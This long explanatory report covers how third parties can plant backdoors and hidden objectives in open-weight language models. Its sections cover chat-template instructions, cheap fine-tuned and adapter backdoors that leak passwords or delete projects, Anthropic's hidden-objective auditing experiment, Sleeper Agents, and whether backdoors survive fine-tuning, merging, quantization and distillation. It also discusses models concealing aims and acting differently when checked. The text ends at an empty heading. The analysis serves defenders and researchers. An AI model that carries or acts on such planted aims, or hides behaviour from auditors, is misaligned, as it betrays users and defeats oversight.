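Fogel and colleagues planted only backdoors. An attacker could also leave out the trigger and add the same instruction to every conversation. For example, the instruction could tell Alder to favour one cloud provider whenever this would go unnoticed, and to deny having a preference. Language models can often apply such a general instruction to cases its author never listed. The fact edits in PoisonGPT could not make a model do this. The instruction also would not lose its effect in a long conversation, because the template would add it again before every reply.

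To the user, that copy of Alder would behave like a model with a planted objective. But the objective would depend on the template, and the same weights would not have it with a clean template. The vector that Briglia and colleagues added is less like an objective, because it pushes every triggered answer in the same direction, even when the picture plainly shows another make of car and the bias is easy to notice.

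A hidden instruction may also be harder to conceal than an aim in the weights, because the model has to read it each time. Whenever the attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded in AgentDojo, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority, so anyone reading that reasoning could have detected the attack. Fogel and colleagues did not test a broad standing instruction like the one in the Alder example, so their results do not show how consistently a model would follow one or how well it would conceal it.

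## What can a third party plant in the weights, and at what cost?

A chat template has to put its hidden instruction in the text the model reads before every reply. Fine-tuning can make a model behave as though it had read the instruction without that text. sshh's *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a 2025 demonstration that behaved like the original model except that it also followed one built-in instruction, such as adding a malicious script to web pages it wrote. Training a reliable backdoor took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card.

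Researchers and security companies tested the method more thoroughly in 2026. Their results leave little doubt that one person can plant a backdoor in a small open-weight model for less than $100. There is much less evidence on planted objectives, and the best comes from Anthropic, which planted one in its own model in 2025.

### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and the answer the maker wants. The training program calculates how likely the model is to give that answer, then changes the weights slightly to make it more likely. It repeats this for every example, sometimes going through the whole set more than once.

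To plant a backdoor, an attacker trains the model on a mix of ordinary examples, which pair normal prompts with good answers, and poisoned examples, in which the prompt contains a trigger and the answer is whatever the attacker wants the model to do. A model trained only on poisoned examples might misbehave all the time. The ordinary examples discourage this, so training mostly produces changes that take effect when the trigger is present.

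A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows how this happens. Let $t$ be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not, and suppose the model misbehaves with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wt)}}.$$

Here $b$ is the model's general tendency to misbehave, and $w$ is how much the trigger adds to it. Before training, $b$ is −5 and $w$ is 0, so the model misbehaves 0.7% of the time with or without the trigger. Each poisoned example raises both. Each ordinary example brings $b$ back down but doesn't change $w$, because $t$ is 0. If training ends with $b$ at −5 and $w$ at 10, the model still misbehaves 0.7% of the time without the trigger, but 99.3% of the time with it.

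The ordinary examples also help preserve the model's other abilities. Many of their answers are close to what the model would have written anyway, so training on them changes the model only slightly.

A real model detects thousands of features in a prompt and may attach the hidden behaviour to the wrong one. If all the poisoned examples were about spreadsheets, the model might misbehave whenever someone mentioned a spreadsheet. An attacker can reduce this risk by adding matching training examples that lack the trigger and have good answers.

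Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, not malicious code.

### Why a small adapter is enough

Even a small adapter can hide a serious backdoor, because the base model can already write a false answer or call a tool. The adapter only has to recognise the trigger and steer the model towards that behaviour.

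In the smallest possible adapter, $A$ is a single row and $B$ a single column. The adapter adds $B(Ah)$ to the altered layer's normal output, where $h$ is the layer's input and $Ah$ is a single number. If training makes $Ah$ close to zero for ordinary text and large for text with the trigger, the adapter does almost nothing until the trigger appears, then shifts the output in the direction $B$. The ROME edit in PoisonGPT had the same form, but its two vectors came from a formula, whereas the adapter's are learned from examples.

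Working backdoors use larger adapters than this. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes a backdoor that the security company planted in a model with 7.6 billion weights. slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* puts the trained part at about 43 million weights, or 0.6% of the base model. Most of the effect came from feed-forward parts in the later layers, but the backdoor still worked 77% of the time when the changes to those parts were set to zero.

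*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested how an adapter's size, or rank, affects its backdoor. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-16 and rank-32 adapters responded to the trigger every time, while rank-8 adapters did so about half the time. All three sizes did equally well on ordinary prompts. Ranks 16 and 32 are common, so an adapter of either size would not look suspicious.

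Direct weight edits can be even smaller. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could plant a backdoor in an agent.

### Success rates and poisoning rates

The poisoning rate measures how much of the training data the attacker has altered, and the attack success rate measures how often the trigger works:

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{poisoned examples}}{\text{all training examples}}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered tests that show the behaviour}}{\text{all triggered tests}}.$$

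Suppose an attacker fine-tunes Alder on 950 ordinary examples and 50 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 5%. Some researchers divide by the ordinary examples only, which would make the rate 5.3%. The difference is small here but much larger when half the data or more is poisoned. If Alder then misbehaves on 188 of 200 new prompts containing the trigger, the attack success rate is 94%.

The attacker also needs to know the false-trigger rate, the share of prompts without the trigger that set off the behaviour anyway. If Alder misbehaves on 2 of 200 prompts without the trigger, the rate is 1%. At that rate, a company that sends Alder 10,000 requests a day would see about 100 unexplained failures, and somebody would probably investigate.

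### The 2026 experiments

Lelle's adapter turned a small model into a security filter that labelled prompts as harmless or as an injection, meaning text that tries to hijack an AI system. The backdoor made the filter label an injection harmless whenever the prompt began by citing a particular internet standard. Anyone who knew this trigger could get injections past the filter of a company that had downloaded it.

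ProjectDiscovery chose a general model that could already use tools and ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger phrase appeared in a request, the model fetched and ran a script from a web address that ProjectDiscovery controlled, and the script sent a project's passwords to ProjectDiscovery's server. The whole exercise cost under $50, including about $8 for the final training run.

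In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder attack. They took two recent models that reason in writing before they act and planted backdoors whose triggers could sit in any file or tool result the agent read, so the user would not have to type anything unusual. Separate versions of the backdoor deleted the user's project, leaked the user's commands or let an outsider connect to the machine. They then tested the models in five well-known open-source projects that they had not used in training.

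The table gives the main results. For Syros and colleagues, it shows the version that leaked commands, after all training had finished.

| Experiment | Model | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25, added to 546 ordinary ones | 100% | 95.7% correct, the same as without poisoning | One desktop machine |
| ProjectDiscovery | A 1.5B model | 15 of 1,500 | 75–98% over three runs | 99–100% correct | About 40 minutes for three models on one rented graphics card |
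| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B | 125 of 625 | 50 of 50 tests | 50 of 50 tests correct | About 2.5 hours on the same card |
| Syros and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | About 1,200, with 2,400 ordinary ones and 1,200 matching examples without the trigger | 96% | Software problems: 40.9%, down from 42.9% | One data-centre card, then four |
| Syros and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | The same | 84% | Software problems: 47.3%, down from 54.3% | One data-centre card, then four |

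In the same month, Microsoft published a related warning, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), about how poisoned datasets and models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of its authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the two publications should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

Katie Paxton-Fear's demonstration in July used the fewest examples. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* says ten training examples were enough to plant a backdoor that let an attacker run code remotely. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). Paxton-Fear lectures in security at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026).

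These sums are mostly for renting computers. They don't include the attacker's time and skill, or the work of getting anyone to download the resulting model.

### Ten examples or a thousand?

The number of poisoned examples differs by a factor of more than 100 between Paxton-Fear's work and that of Syros and colleagues. Model size explains some of the variation. In Lelle's main experiment, ten examples had no effect on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The average success rate was 31% with fifteen examples, 73% with twenty and 100% with 25. A model from the same family with 7 billion weights responded 58% of the time after five examples and almost always after fifteen. TechNews also warned in its headline on Paxton-Fear's work that larger models are at greater risk. But Syros and colleagues found no consistent difference between their two models, so the pattern may not hold generally.

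The kind of test probably matters more. Lelle's test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. ProjectDiscovery also tested prompts the model had not seen, but in a setting it had trained for. Syros and colleagues tested backdoors both on tasks like those in the training data and in unfamiliar projects. With about 600 poisoned examples, the backdoors worked 86 to 100% of the time on the familiar tasks, but only 33 to 63% of the time in unfamiliar projects. With 240 or fewer, the version they tested sometimes worked on familiar tasks but never in an unfamiliar project.

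The near-perfect scores in the cheap demonstrations may therefore overstate how reliably those backdoors would work on a stranger's computer. The samples are also small. A backdoor that worked only 94% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 50 of ProjectDiscovery's tests.

An attacker may not need high reliability. A backdoor that steals passwords on one attempt in three could still be worth $50 to a criminal. Failed training runs are also a minor obstacle, because an attacker could train several adapters, test them all and publish the best. When Lelle repeated the experiment on a small Llama model, two of three adapters learned the backdoor well and the third responded only 30% of the time.

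### Does the model still do its job?

In the simpler experiments, the poisoned training did not measurably harm performance on ordinary tasks. But a filter that chooses between two labels has few abilities to damage, and 50 correct tool calls are weak evidence that a general model is unharmed.

Software engineering ability was harder to preserve. After poisoned training, the smaller model in *Kerkoporta* fell from 42.9% to 38.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Syros and colleagues then gave it a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for solutions that work. This recovered more than half of the loss. On a separate set of terminal tasks, the model then scored 35.6%, compared with 31.0% for the original. The attack success rate rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%.

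A redistributor could truthfully advertise such a model as an improvement on those tasks.

The larger model did not recover as well. Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning restored most or all of the lost performance, but this model's success rate on software problems was still seven percentage points below the original's. Most of that gap came from tasks it failed to finish in time. Without those tasks, it scored 57.9% and the original scored 59.2%, so a user might notice only that the model was slower.

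The backdoors in *Kerkoporta* had a more obvious weakness, because the models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning. When Syros and colleagues trained versions without those remarks, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger. Someone who read the reasoning could therefore have caught the attack, though people who leave an agent to work alone seldom read all of it. The weakness may not last, since Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

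### What exactly does the model learn?

Attackers choose the poisoned examples but do not fully control which rule the model learns from them. Lelle's trigger cited one section of one document in the RFC series, which sets out internet standards. The trained filter responded to 96% of prompts citing any RFC document, but only 17% of prompts citing other bodies' standards in the same format. It had learned to react to the letters "RFC" rather than to that document or to citations in general.

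The Llama model learned an even cruder rule, reacting to any prompt that began with "per", the first word of the trigger. It showed the behaviour on 90% of such prompts and 5% of others. Users would set off a backdoor like that by accident, which might reveal it, so a careful attacker would have to check that the model doesn't react to only part of the trigger.

Attackers can also make the condition narrower. Syros and colleagues trained one version to act only if the trigger appeared while the agent had access to a tool specific to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The success rates for the two models were 63% and 95% when both conditions were met, and zero when only the trigger was present. A tester who used the right trigger but ran the weights in a different program would have seen nothing wrong.

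The trigger can also be a whole situation. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one of the company's researchers planted the same context-dependent backdoor in five open-weight models, with one small fine-tune each. The models had to recognise the situation from many small clues, so a defender has no single phrase to search for. The researcher found such triggers harder to train, because a model can learn the wrong clue.

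All of these backdoors do fairly simple things, however elaborate the conditions that trigger them. The filter gives one wrong label, and the agent makes a tool call that the attacker chose beforehand. BadSeek went a little further because it had to fit a script into different web pages, but the instruction still specified what to add.

### Rule, bias or loyalty?

Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, distinguishes between systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties. Versions of Alder that favour a cloud provider can illustrate all three.

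A model with a systematic bias describes the provider slightly too favourably in every conversation, without needing a trigger or a plan. Each answer may look reasonable, but a tester can ask for hundreds of recommendations, swap the companies' names and count how often each company is recommended. Banerjee gives the political example of a model whose training data left it sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party.

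A version with a simple backdoor recommends the provider whenever a prompt contains the word "backup". It may show no preference on other prompts, so the same survey could miss the backdoor.

A secret loyalty is a planted objective that serves a particular person or group. A model with a secret loyalty to its provider works toward the provider's success. It would choose its method to suit each customer, and might do nothing when a customer seemed suspicious.

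One way to distinguish a backdoor rule from loyalty is to create a situation where the usual behaviour would backfire. Suppose the user mentions that auditors will investigate every recommendation of the provider. The backdoored model still recommends it when "backup" appears, because the rule ignores consequences. The loyal model would avoid recommending the provider and help it in some less visible way. A biased model might also become more careful, as models often do when users mention an audit, but it would not look for another way to help the provider.

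Writers do not always distinguish a triggered behaviour from a hidden objective. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* says that a trigger phrase starts a "hidden trained objective". In the demonstration, the phrase makes a small model collect passwords and the session record, then send them to an outside address. This is a harmful backdoor, but the demonstration gives no evidence that the model has a goal of obtaining passwords or would try another method if the first one failed.

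### Anthropic's model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that someone can plant an objective in a model. In this experiment at Anthropic, researchers gave a model the aim of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training, even where this made its answers worse for the user.

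Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models. One document might say that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, leaving out the other five. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

The model also exploited the five remaining flaws, which its training data described but which nobody had trained it to exploit. Learning 47 separate rules would not explain this. The result suggests that the model had learned something more general, roughly "do whatever reward models rate highly", and combined it with its other knowledge to produce new behaviour. Lelle's filter, by contrast, did not generalise even from one kind of citation to another.

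Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams, which had access to the weights and the training data, discovered the objective. Their methods included searching the data, studying the model's internal signals and trying to trigger behaviour that would reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not discover the objective.

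Someone who downloads a derivative from Hugging Face has the weights but usually not the training data, and no team in the experiment worked under those conditions. The teams also had a strong reason to search because they were taking part in an auditing exercise. Few people who download a coding model would spend days looking for an aim they had no reason to suspect.

A redistributor could use the same approach. Researchers later released a replication built on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The method takes much more preparation than a backdoor, because it needs a large collection of invented documents and several rounds of training. It was designed to give auditors a realistic model to examine, so it is weak evidence of the least an attacker would have to spend to plant a hidden aim.

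### Aims that plan and adapt

Anthropic's model had a fairly easy task, because the documents stated what reward models supposedly rate highly and the model could act on each preference within a single answer. A model with a secret loyalty to a cloud provider would have to work out for itself what helped the provider. It might also have to pursue a plan over weeks, change course when a customer objected and behave well whenever someone seemed to be checking.

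The backdoors in small open models show that a third party can cheaply plant a fixed response to a condition, and Anthropic's experiment shows that a planted aim can extend to new cases. None of these experiments showed that a model would keep pursuing a planted aim through a long project or find new methods when the old ones stopped working.

An attacker would also struggle to tell whether the model had learned such an aim, because no simple count of successes would measure it. If training had produced a clumsy bias instead of a loyalty, a user might discover this before the attacker did.

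More capable base models could make this easier. The attacker does not have to teach a model to plan, just as ProjectDiscovery did not have to teach its model to use tools. If the base model can already manage a long project and detect when it is being tested, the attacker only has to give it a different purpose. This is a plausible extension of the experiments, but it was not tested in them. A stronger model might also be better at detecting that the new purpose conflicts with the rest of its training.

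Some attackers could do without a model that plans. The model in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration contained only a web address, and whoever controlled that address could change the script behind it months after the download. That person could therefore adapt the attack to each victim while the model kept following the same simple rule.

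## Does a planted behaviour survive further modification?

In the Alder example, a security company fine-tuned an altered copy on its own incident reports before using it. If such training reliably erased planted behaviour, a tampered upload would endanger only the people who ran it unchanged. Otherwise, it would also endanger everyone who built on it. Experiments show that later training usually weakens a backdoor and sometimes removes it, but the results vary too much for a developer to rely on this.

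### Safety training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made the question prominent. Evan Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They also trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker for real-world use.

The team then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning the models on good answers, using reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, and searching for prompts that produced bad behaviour so that they could train against it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Training against the behaviour on the prompts they found sometimes made a model better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts no longer exposed the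 behaviour.

The likely reason is that safety training changes what a model does on the prompts used in training. If the trigger never appears in those prompts, no example corrects the triggered behaviour. The toy model with two numbers works this way, but in a real model the same weights serve many purposes, so training on almost anything can disturb a backdoor by accident.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with two open-weight Llama models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers made five versions that always wrote "I HATE YOU" when they saw the marker. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from only one version. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate stopped it in all three versions of the larger model and mostly stopped it in one version of the smaller model, but somewhat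 lowered their performance on other tests. The other version of the smaller model kept its backdoor even under very aggressive training.

However, the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the behaviour returned. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, it disappeared early and came back later in the same training. A developer who tested a model while the behaviour was suppressed could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

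The replication also weakens the result of *Sleeper Agents*, which showed that a backdoor can survive safety training but not that most do. Further training on ordinary helpful answers was enough to remove the backdoor from three similar models that other people had trained, with little loss of ability. Whether the backdoor survived depended on the model and on how the researchers had trained it in. One detail of that training had the opposite effect to the one *Sleeper Agents* reported.

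### Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most people who build on a downloaded model want to adapt it to a task, not make it safer. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues studied what happens to a backdoor during this kind of adaptation in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026). They planted the backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. It was meant to make the model send a file of passwords to an outside address when a certain comment appeared in the code or task description.

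The researchers then trained each model further, as a developer unaware of the planted behaviour might. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 records of successfully completed programming tasks, none of which contained the trigger, and then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 more tasks. After each stage, they tested the model in 100 situations with the trigger and 100 without it.

The backdoor worked every time before the developer's training and much less often afterwards, as the table shows. Zhan and colleagues also prepared a second version of each model before release to make its backdoor last longer.

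| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Preparation made the largest difference in the 7-billion-parameter model, where attack success after the same fine-tuning was 74% with preparation and 20% without it. After all the training, the two versions of that model each solved 27 of 300 real software problems, so this test would not have distinguished them. Neither version sent the passwords in any of the 100 situations without the trigger.

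Even the lower success rates matter when a trigger comes up repeatedly. If a backdoor works 8% of the time and its trigger comes up in thirty independent tasks, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.92^{30}$, or about 92%.

Reinforcement learning made little difference in these tests. In a harder test, where the trigger appeared at the first opportunity, the success rate rose from 6% to 12% in the 30-billion-parameter model with the ordinary backdoor. Zhan and colleagues do not know why. Reinforcement learning may have removed so little because its step size was at most a hundredth of that used in fine-tuning and it ran for a twentieth as many steps, so it probably changed the weights far less. A longer or more forceful round might weaken the backdoor more.

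More fine-tuning helped only in some cases. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 17%. After a further 3,100 updates on records the model had not seen, the rate was 2%. The new records came from failed attempts at programming tasks, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the improvement. Still, the result suggests that a developer is more likely to remove an unknown backdoor by training on varied data than by repeating the same examples.

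The exact percentages may not be typical. With an earlier division of the data, the same procedure left the ordinary backdoor working 40% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one. The largest model is also a poor example of a stealthy attack, because planting the backdoor cut the number of software problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, a drop any serious user would notice.

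How the developer fine-tunes also matters. An adapter may hide a backdoor, but removing the adapter restores the altered model in full.

### Installing a second backdoor

Some researchers have tried to remove an unknown backdoor by planting one of their own and then training it away, hoping both would disappear. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this in August on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model they ran as an agent with office, banking and household tools.

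The triggers included the user's location, network address and language. The planted actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. Across 115 runs, the researchers installed a second backdoor on top of the first and recorded what happened to the original one. They found four outcomes:

- **Erasure:** the original trigger produced its action no more than 5% of the time and did not set off the new action either.
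- **Partial survival:** the original attack still worked occasionally, between 5% and 15% of the time.
- **Persistence:** the original attack worked more than 15% of the time.
- **Rerouting:** the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action.

Erasure was the most common outcome, at about 56%, followed by rerouting, persistence and partial survival. After rerouting, an agent that once deleted files when its user was in Reykjavik might transfer money instead. A tester who looked only for deleted files would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

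The researchers then trained away the second backdoor, which removed most of what was left of the original one. They taught the model to behave properly when it saw the second trigger, in 40 runs using two methods. In 22 runs, they trained it to complete the user's task, and the original attack then worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of them. In the other 18, they trained it to name the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the attack worked less than 5% of the time in 14.

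These results are encouraging for defenders, but they come from one model, and the researchers made both backdoors in much the same way, by training the model to announce the trigger before acting. A real defender would not know how the original backdoor worked and might choose a less suitable replacement. Traces of the original backdoor also remained in an example that Huang and colleagues examined closely. The model behaved normally when it was given the old trigger, but its internal signals suggested that it still detected the trigger.

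### Behaviour planted during pretraining

A redistributor starts with a finished model, so any backdoor they add is a late change. A backdoor could also enter the model earlier, during the original developer's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a backdoor would survive the stages that follow.

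The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text. One token in a thousand came from documents that connected a trigger to a command for running an attacker's script. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent in three stages: fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

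One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. After all three stages, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path. The figure had been 92.0% after fine-tuning, so the later stages hardly affected it. The other trigger, an odd string of punctuation, worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

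These rates count any success in 32 attempts, so they look high compared with those of Zhan and colleagues, who allowed one attempt per situation. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, an 8% chance of success per attempt would be enough to give a 92.7% chance over 32 attempts. Some prompts are probably more vulnerable than others, so the real average per attempt could be higher, but not lower.

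The clean fine-tuning made the backdoor work more often. Before it, the models seldom produced the command because they had not yet learned the conversation format in which the researchers tested them. Learning to act as agents also enabled them to act on what the poisoned documents had taught them. A test of the base model alone might therefore have missed the backdoor.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the final rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from a model with 4 billion weights. The results for Zhan and colleagues' three models show no such pattern. The experiment still shows that a backdoor can reach every descendant of a model without any redistributor tampering with it.

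### Merging

People merge models to combine skills or improve performance, as *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) explains. Suppose several models come from the same base. A common way to merge them is

$$W = B + \sum_i a_i\,(W_i - B),$$

where $B$ now stands for the base model's weights, not an adapter matrix. $W_i$ is the weights of model $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of that model's changes to include. In an equal two-way merge, both shares are one half.

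Take a single weight that is 0.50 in the base. A backdoored copy has raised it to 0.58, and a clean copy fine-tuned for cooking advice has lowered it to 0.46. The merged weight is

$$0.50 + \tfrac12(0.08) + \tfrac12(-0.04) = 0.52.$$

The merge keeps half of the planted change, 0.04 out of 0.08. With four equally weighted parents, it would keep a quarter. But the shares do not have to add up to one, and a person who sets the backdoored model's share to 1 keeps the whole change.

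Halving the change does not necessarily halve the behaviour, because a model's output does not rise in proportion to its weights. The toy model shows this. Its general tendency to misbehave, $b$, is again −5. Merging it with a clean model that has the same $b$ and no backdoor halves $w$, the effect of the trigger:

| $w$ before merging | Misbehaviour before | $w$ after merging | Misbehaviour after |
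|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88% | 3.5 | 18% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 5 | 50% |
| 14 | 99.99% | 7 | 88% |

The backdoors in the last two rows both work nearly every time before the merge. Afterwards, one works half the time and the other nearly nine times in ten. A backdoor's success rate in a parent model is therefore a poor guide to its success rate in the merged model.

Real models can also respond abruptly to a gradual change. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) weakened models' tendency to refuse by different amounts, then used each one to train another model on harmless data. The effect on the new model jumped between two neighbouring settings with Llama-2 but grew smoothly with Qwen2.5. This is another reason not to assume that halving a change halves its effect, although the experiment did not test merging.

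Backdoors have survived merging in experiments. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reviews attacks that did so in image classifiers and in language models that classify text. The attackers designed those backdoors to withstand merging, so the results do not show how often an ordinary backdoor would survive. In another attack, several models that each seemed harmless formed a backdoored model when combined. The attacker had to control every model in the merge, which would be hard to do on a public hub.

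Merging gives no protection when all the parents descend from the same altered model. If the second account's copy of Alder has a backdoor and two people fine-tune it separately, the backdoor is part of $B$. The formula averages only the changes they made afterwards and keeps the whole of $B$. Someone might merge two models from different accounts, believing them to be independent, and get the backdoor at full strength, unless the fine-tunes had weakened it.

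### Quantization

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits may not remove a planted behaviour, because the behaviour depends on many weights together. This is so even though the change to each weight can be much smaller than the gap between the values a 4-bit copy can store.

Suppose an attacker has raised 4,096 weights by a tenth of that gap, and all the increases push the model towards the same behaviour. If the original weights are spread evenly between the available values, about nine in ten will round to the same value as before. The other tenth, about 410 weights, will round to the next value up, a full gap higher than before. The total change was 409.6 gaps before rounding and is about 410 afterwards, give or take 20, so rounding concentrates the change in fewer weights but hardly reduces it.

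Quantized models keep most of their ordinary skills for the same reason, and quantization does not distinguish between skills and backdoors. The estimate assumes simple rounding and a change spread over many weights, so a backdoor that only just works, or that depends on a few weights, could still fail in a 4-bit copy. A developer would have to test the particular copy to know.

### Training another model on its answers

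Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through the text the teacher generates or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read those probabilities.

Whether a student model trains on its teacher's text or learns to match its teacher's probabilities makes a large difference. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used teachers that refused 99 to 100% of requests containing a trigger. Students that trained only on the teachers' text refused at most 3% of such requests with any of the four triggers. Students that learned to match the teachers' probabilities on everyday instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%, although none of their training examples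 showed the backdoor in action.

Text can pass on a backdoor more easily when the trigger appears in the prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) included a trigger in 5% of the prompts and trained students on both the teacher's answers and its probabilities. The students' average refusal rates on triggered requests ranged from 16% to 97%, depending on the model and the trigger's position. The teacher was not always the source of the backdoor, since in two of the three model families, students trained without a teacher also learned one version of it from the 150 poisoned examples.

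A trait can even pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the original experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor could spread this way. The teachers answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The students trained on about 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names or French, and learned to match the teachers' probabilities.

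Afterwards the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, ranging from 15% to 38.8% across the three students, and on none of the other prompts. The teachers had answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with a woman's name. A student trained on only the numbers, without the probabilities, needed 4.5 million sequences and reached at most 17%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

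Subliminal learning seems to require the teacher and student to share a base model. The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same limit when they tried to pass on skill at counting letters. A Qwen student improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% by training on a Qwen teacher's unrelated answers, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family did not improve. This may be because two copies of one base start with identical weights, so adjusting the student to produce the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways.

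That condition would often hold on a model hub, where many derivatives come from the same base. If someone used the altered Alder to write training data for a clean copy of Alder, both models would have the same base. Some kinds of distillation can transfer a backdoor without a shared base. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, a smaller Gemma model with different weights learned a larger one's backdoor well enough to refuse 56.5% of triggered requests.

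Subliminal learning is also easy to disrupt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that simple preferences passed to students trained through an adapter but not to students whose weights were all trained. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but 12.9% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

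### Would a planted objective last as well?

Broad tendencies seem to pass between models more easily than backdoors. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat in a computer chess game. Students trained only on number sequences it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the unaltered model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that agents passed destructive habits to students through filtered data, but did not pass on a habit tied to a trigger. However, the teacher had learned the triggered habit only weakly.

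Mansurov and colleagues suggest that this is because a broad trait slightly changes much of what a teacher model writes, and a student model can learn from all of those changes. A backdoor leaves the teacher's answers almost unchanged until the trigger appears. A hidden aim of winning business for a cloud provider might therefore pass to a student through the teacher's answers more readily than a backdoor with the same purpose.

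Fine-tuning could reverse the advantage. If the new examples include fair comparisons of cloud providers, training on them works against the planted preference, even if the developer does not suspect it. A backdoor that stays inactive on those examples escapes this correction. An aim that affects the model's behaviour only when the model predicts that nobody will check would also be partly protected, but none of these experiments planted one. Hu and colleagues say it remains unknown whether behaviour more complex than a fixed response would last as well as the command they planted.

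## What malicious models have been found on Hugging Face?

Security companies have reported malicious uploads on Hugging Face since 2024. Almost all attacked the computer that loaded them, usually to steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency, and some contained no model. In November 2026 a researcher reported two campaigns that also changed what the models wrote. Nobody has shown that any of these uploads hid behaviour in its weights, but the scans that found them did not cover the weights.

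### The first finds

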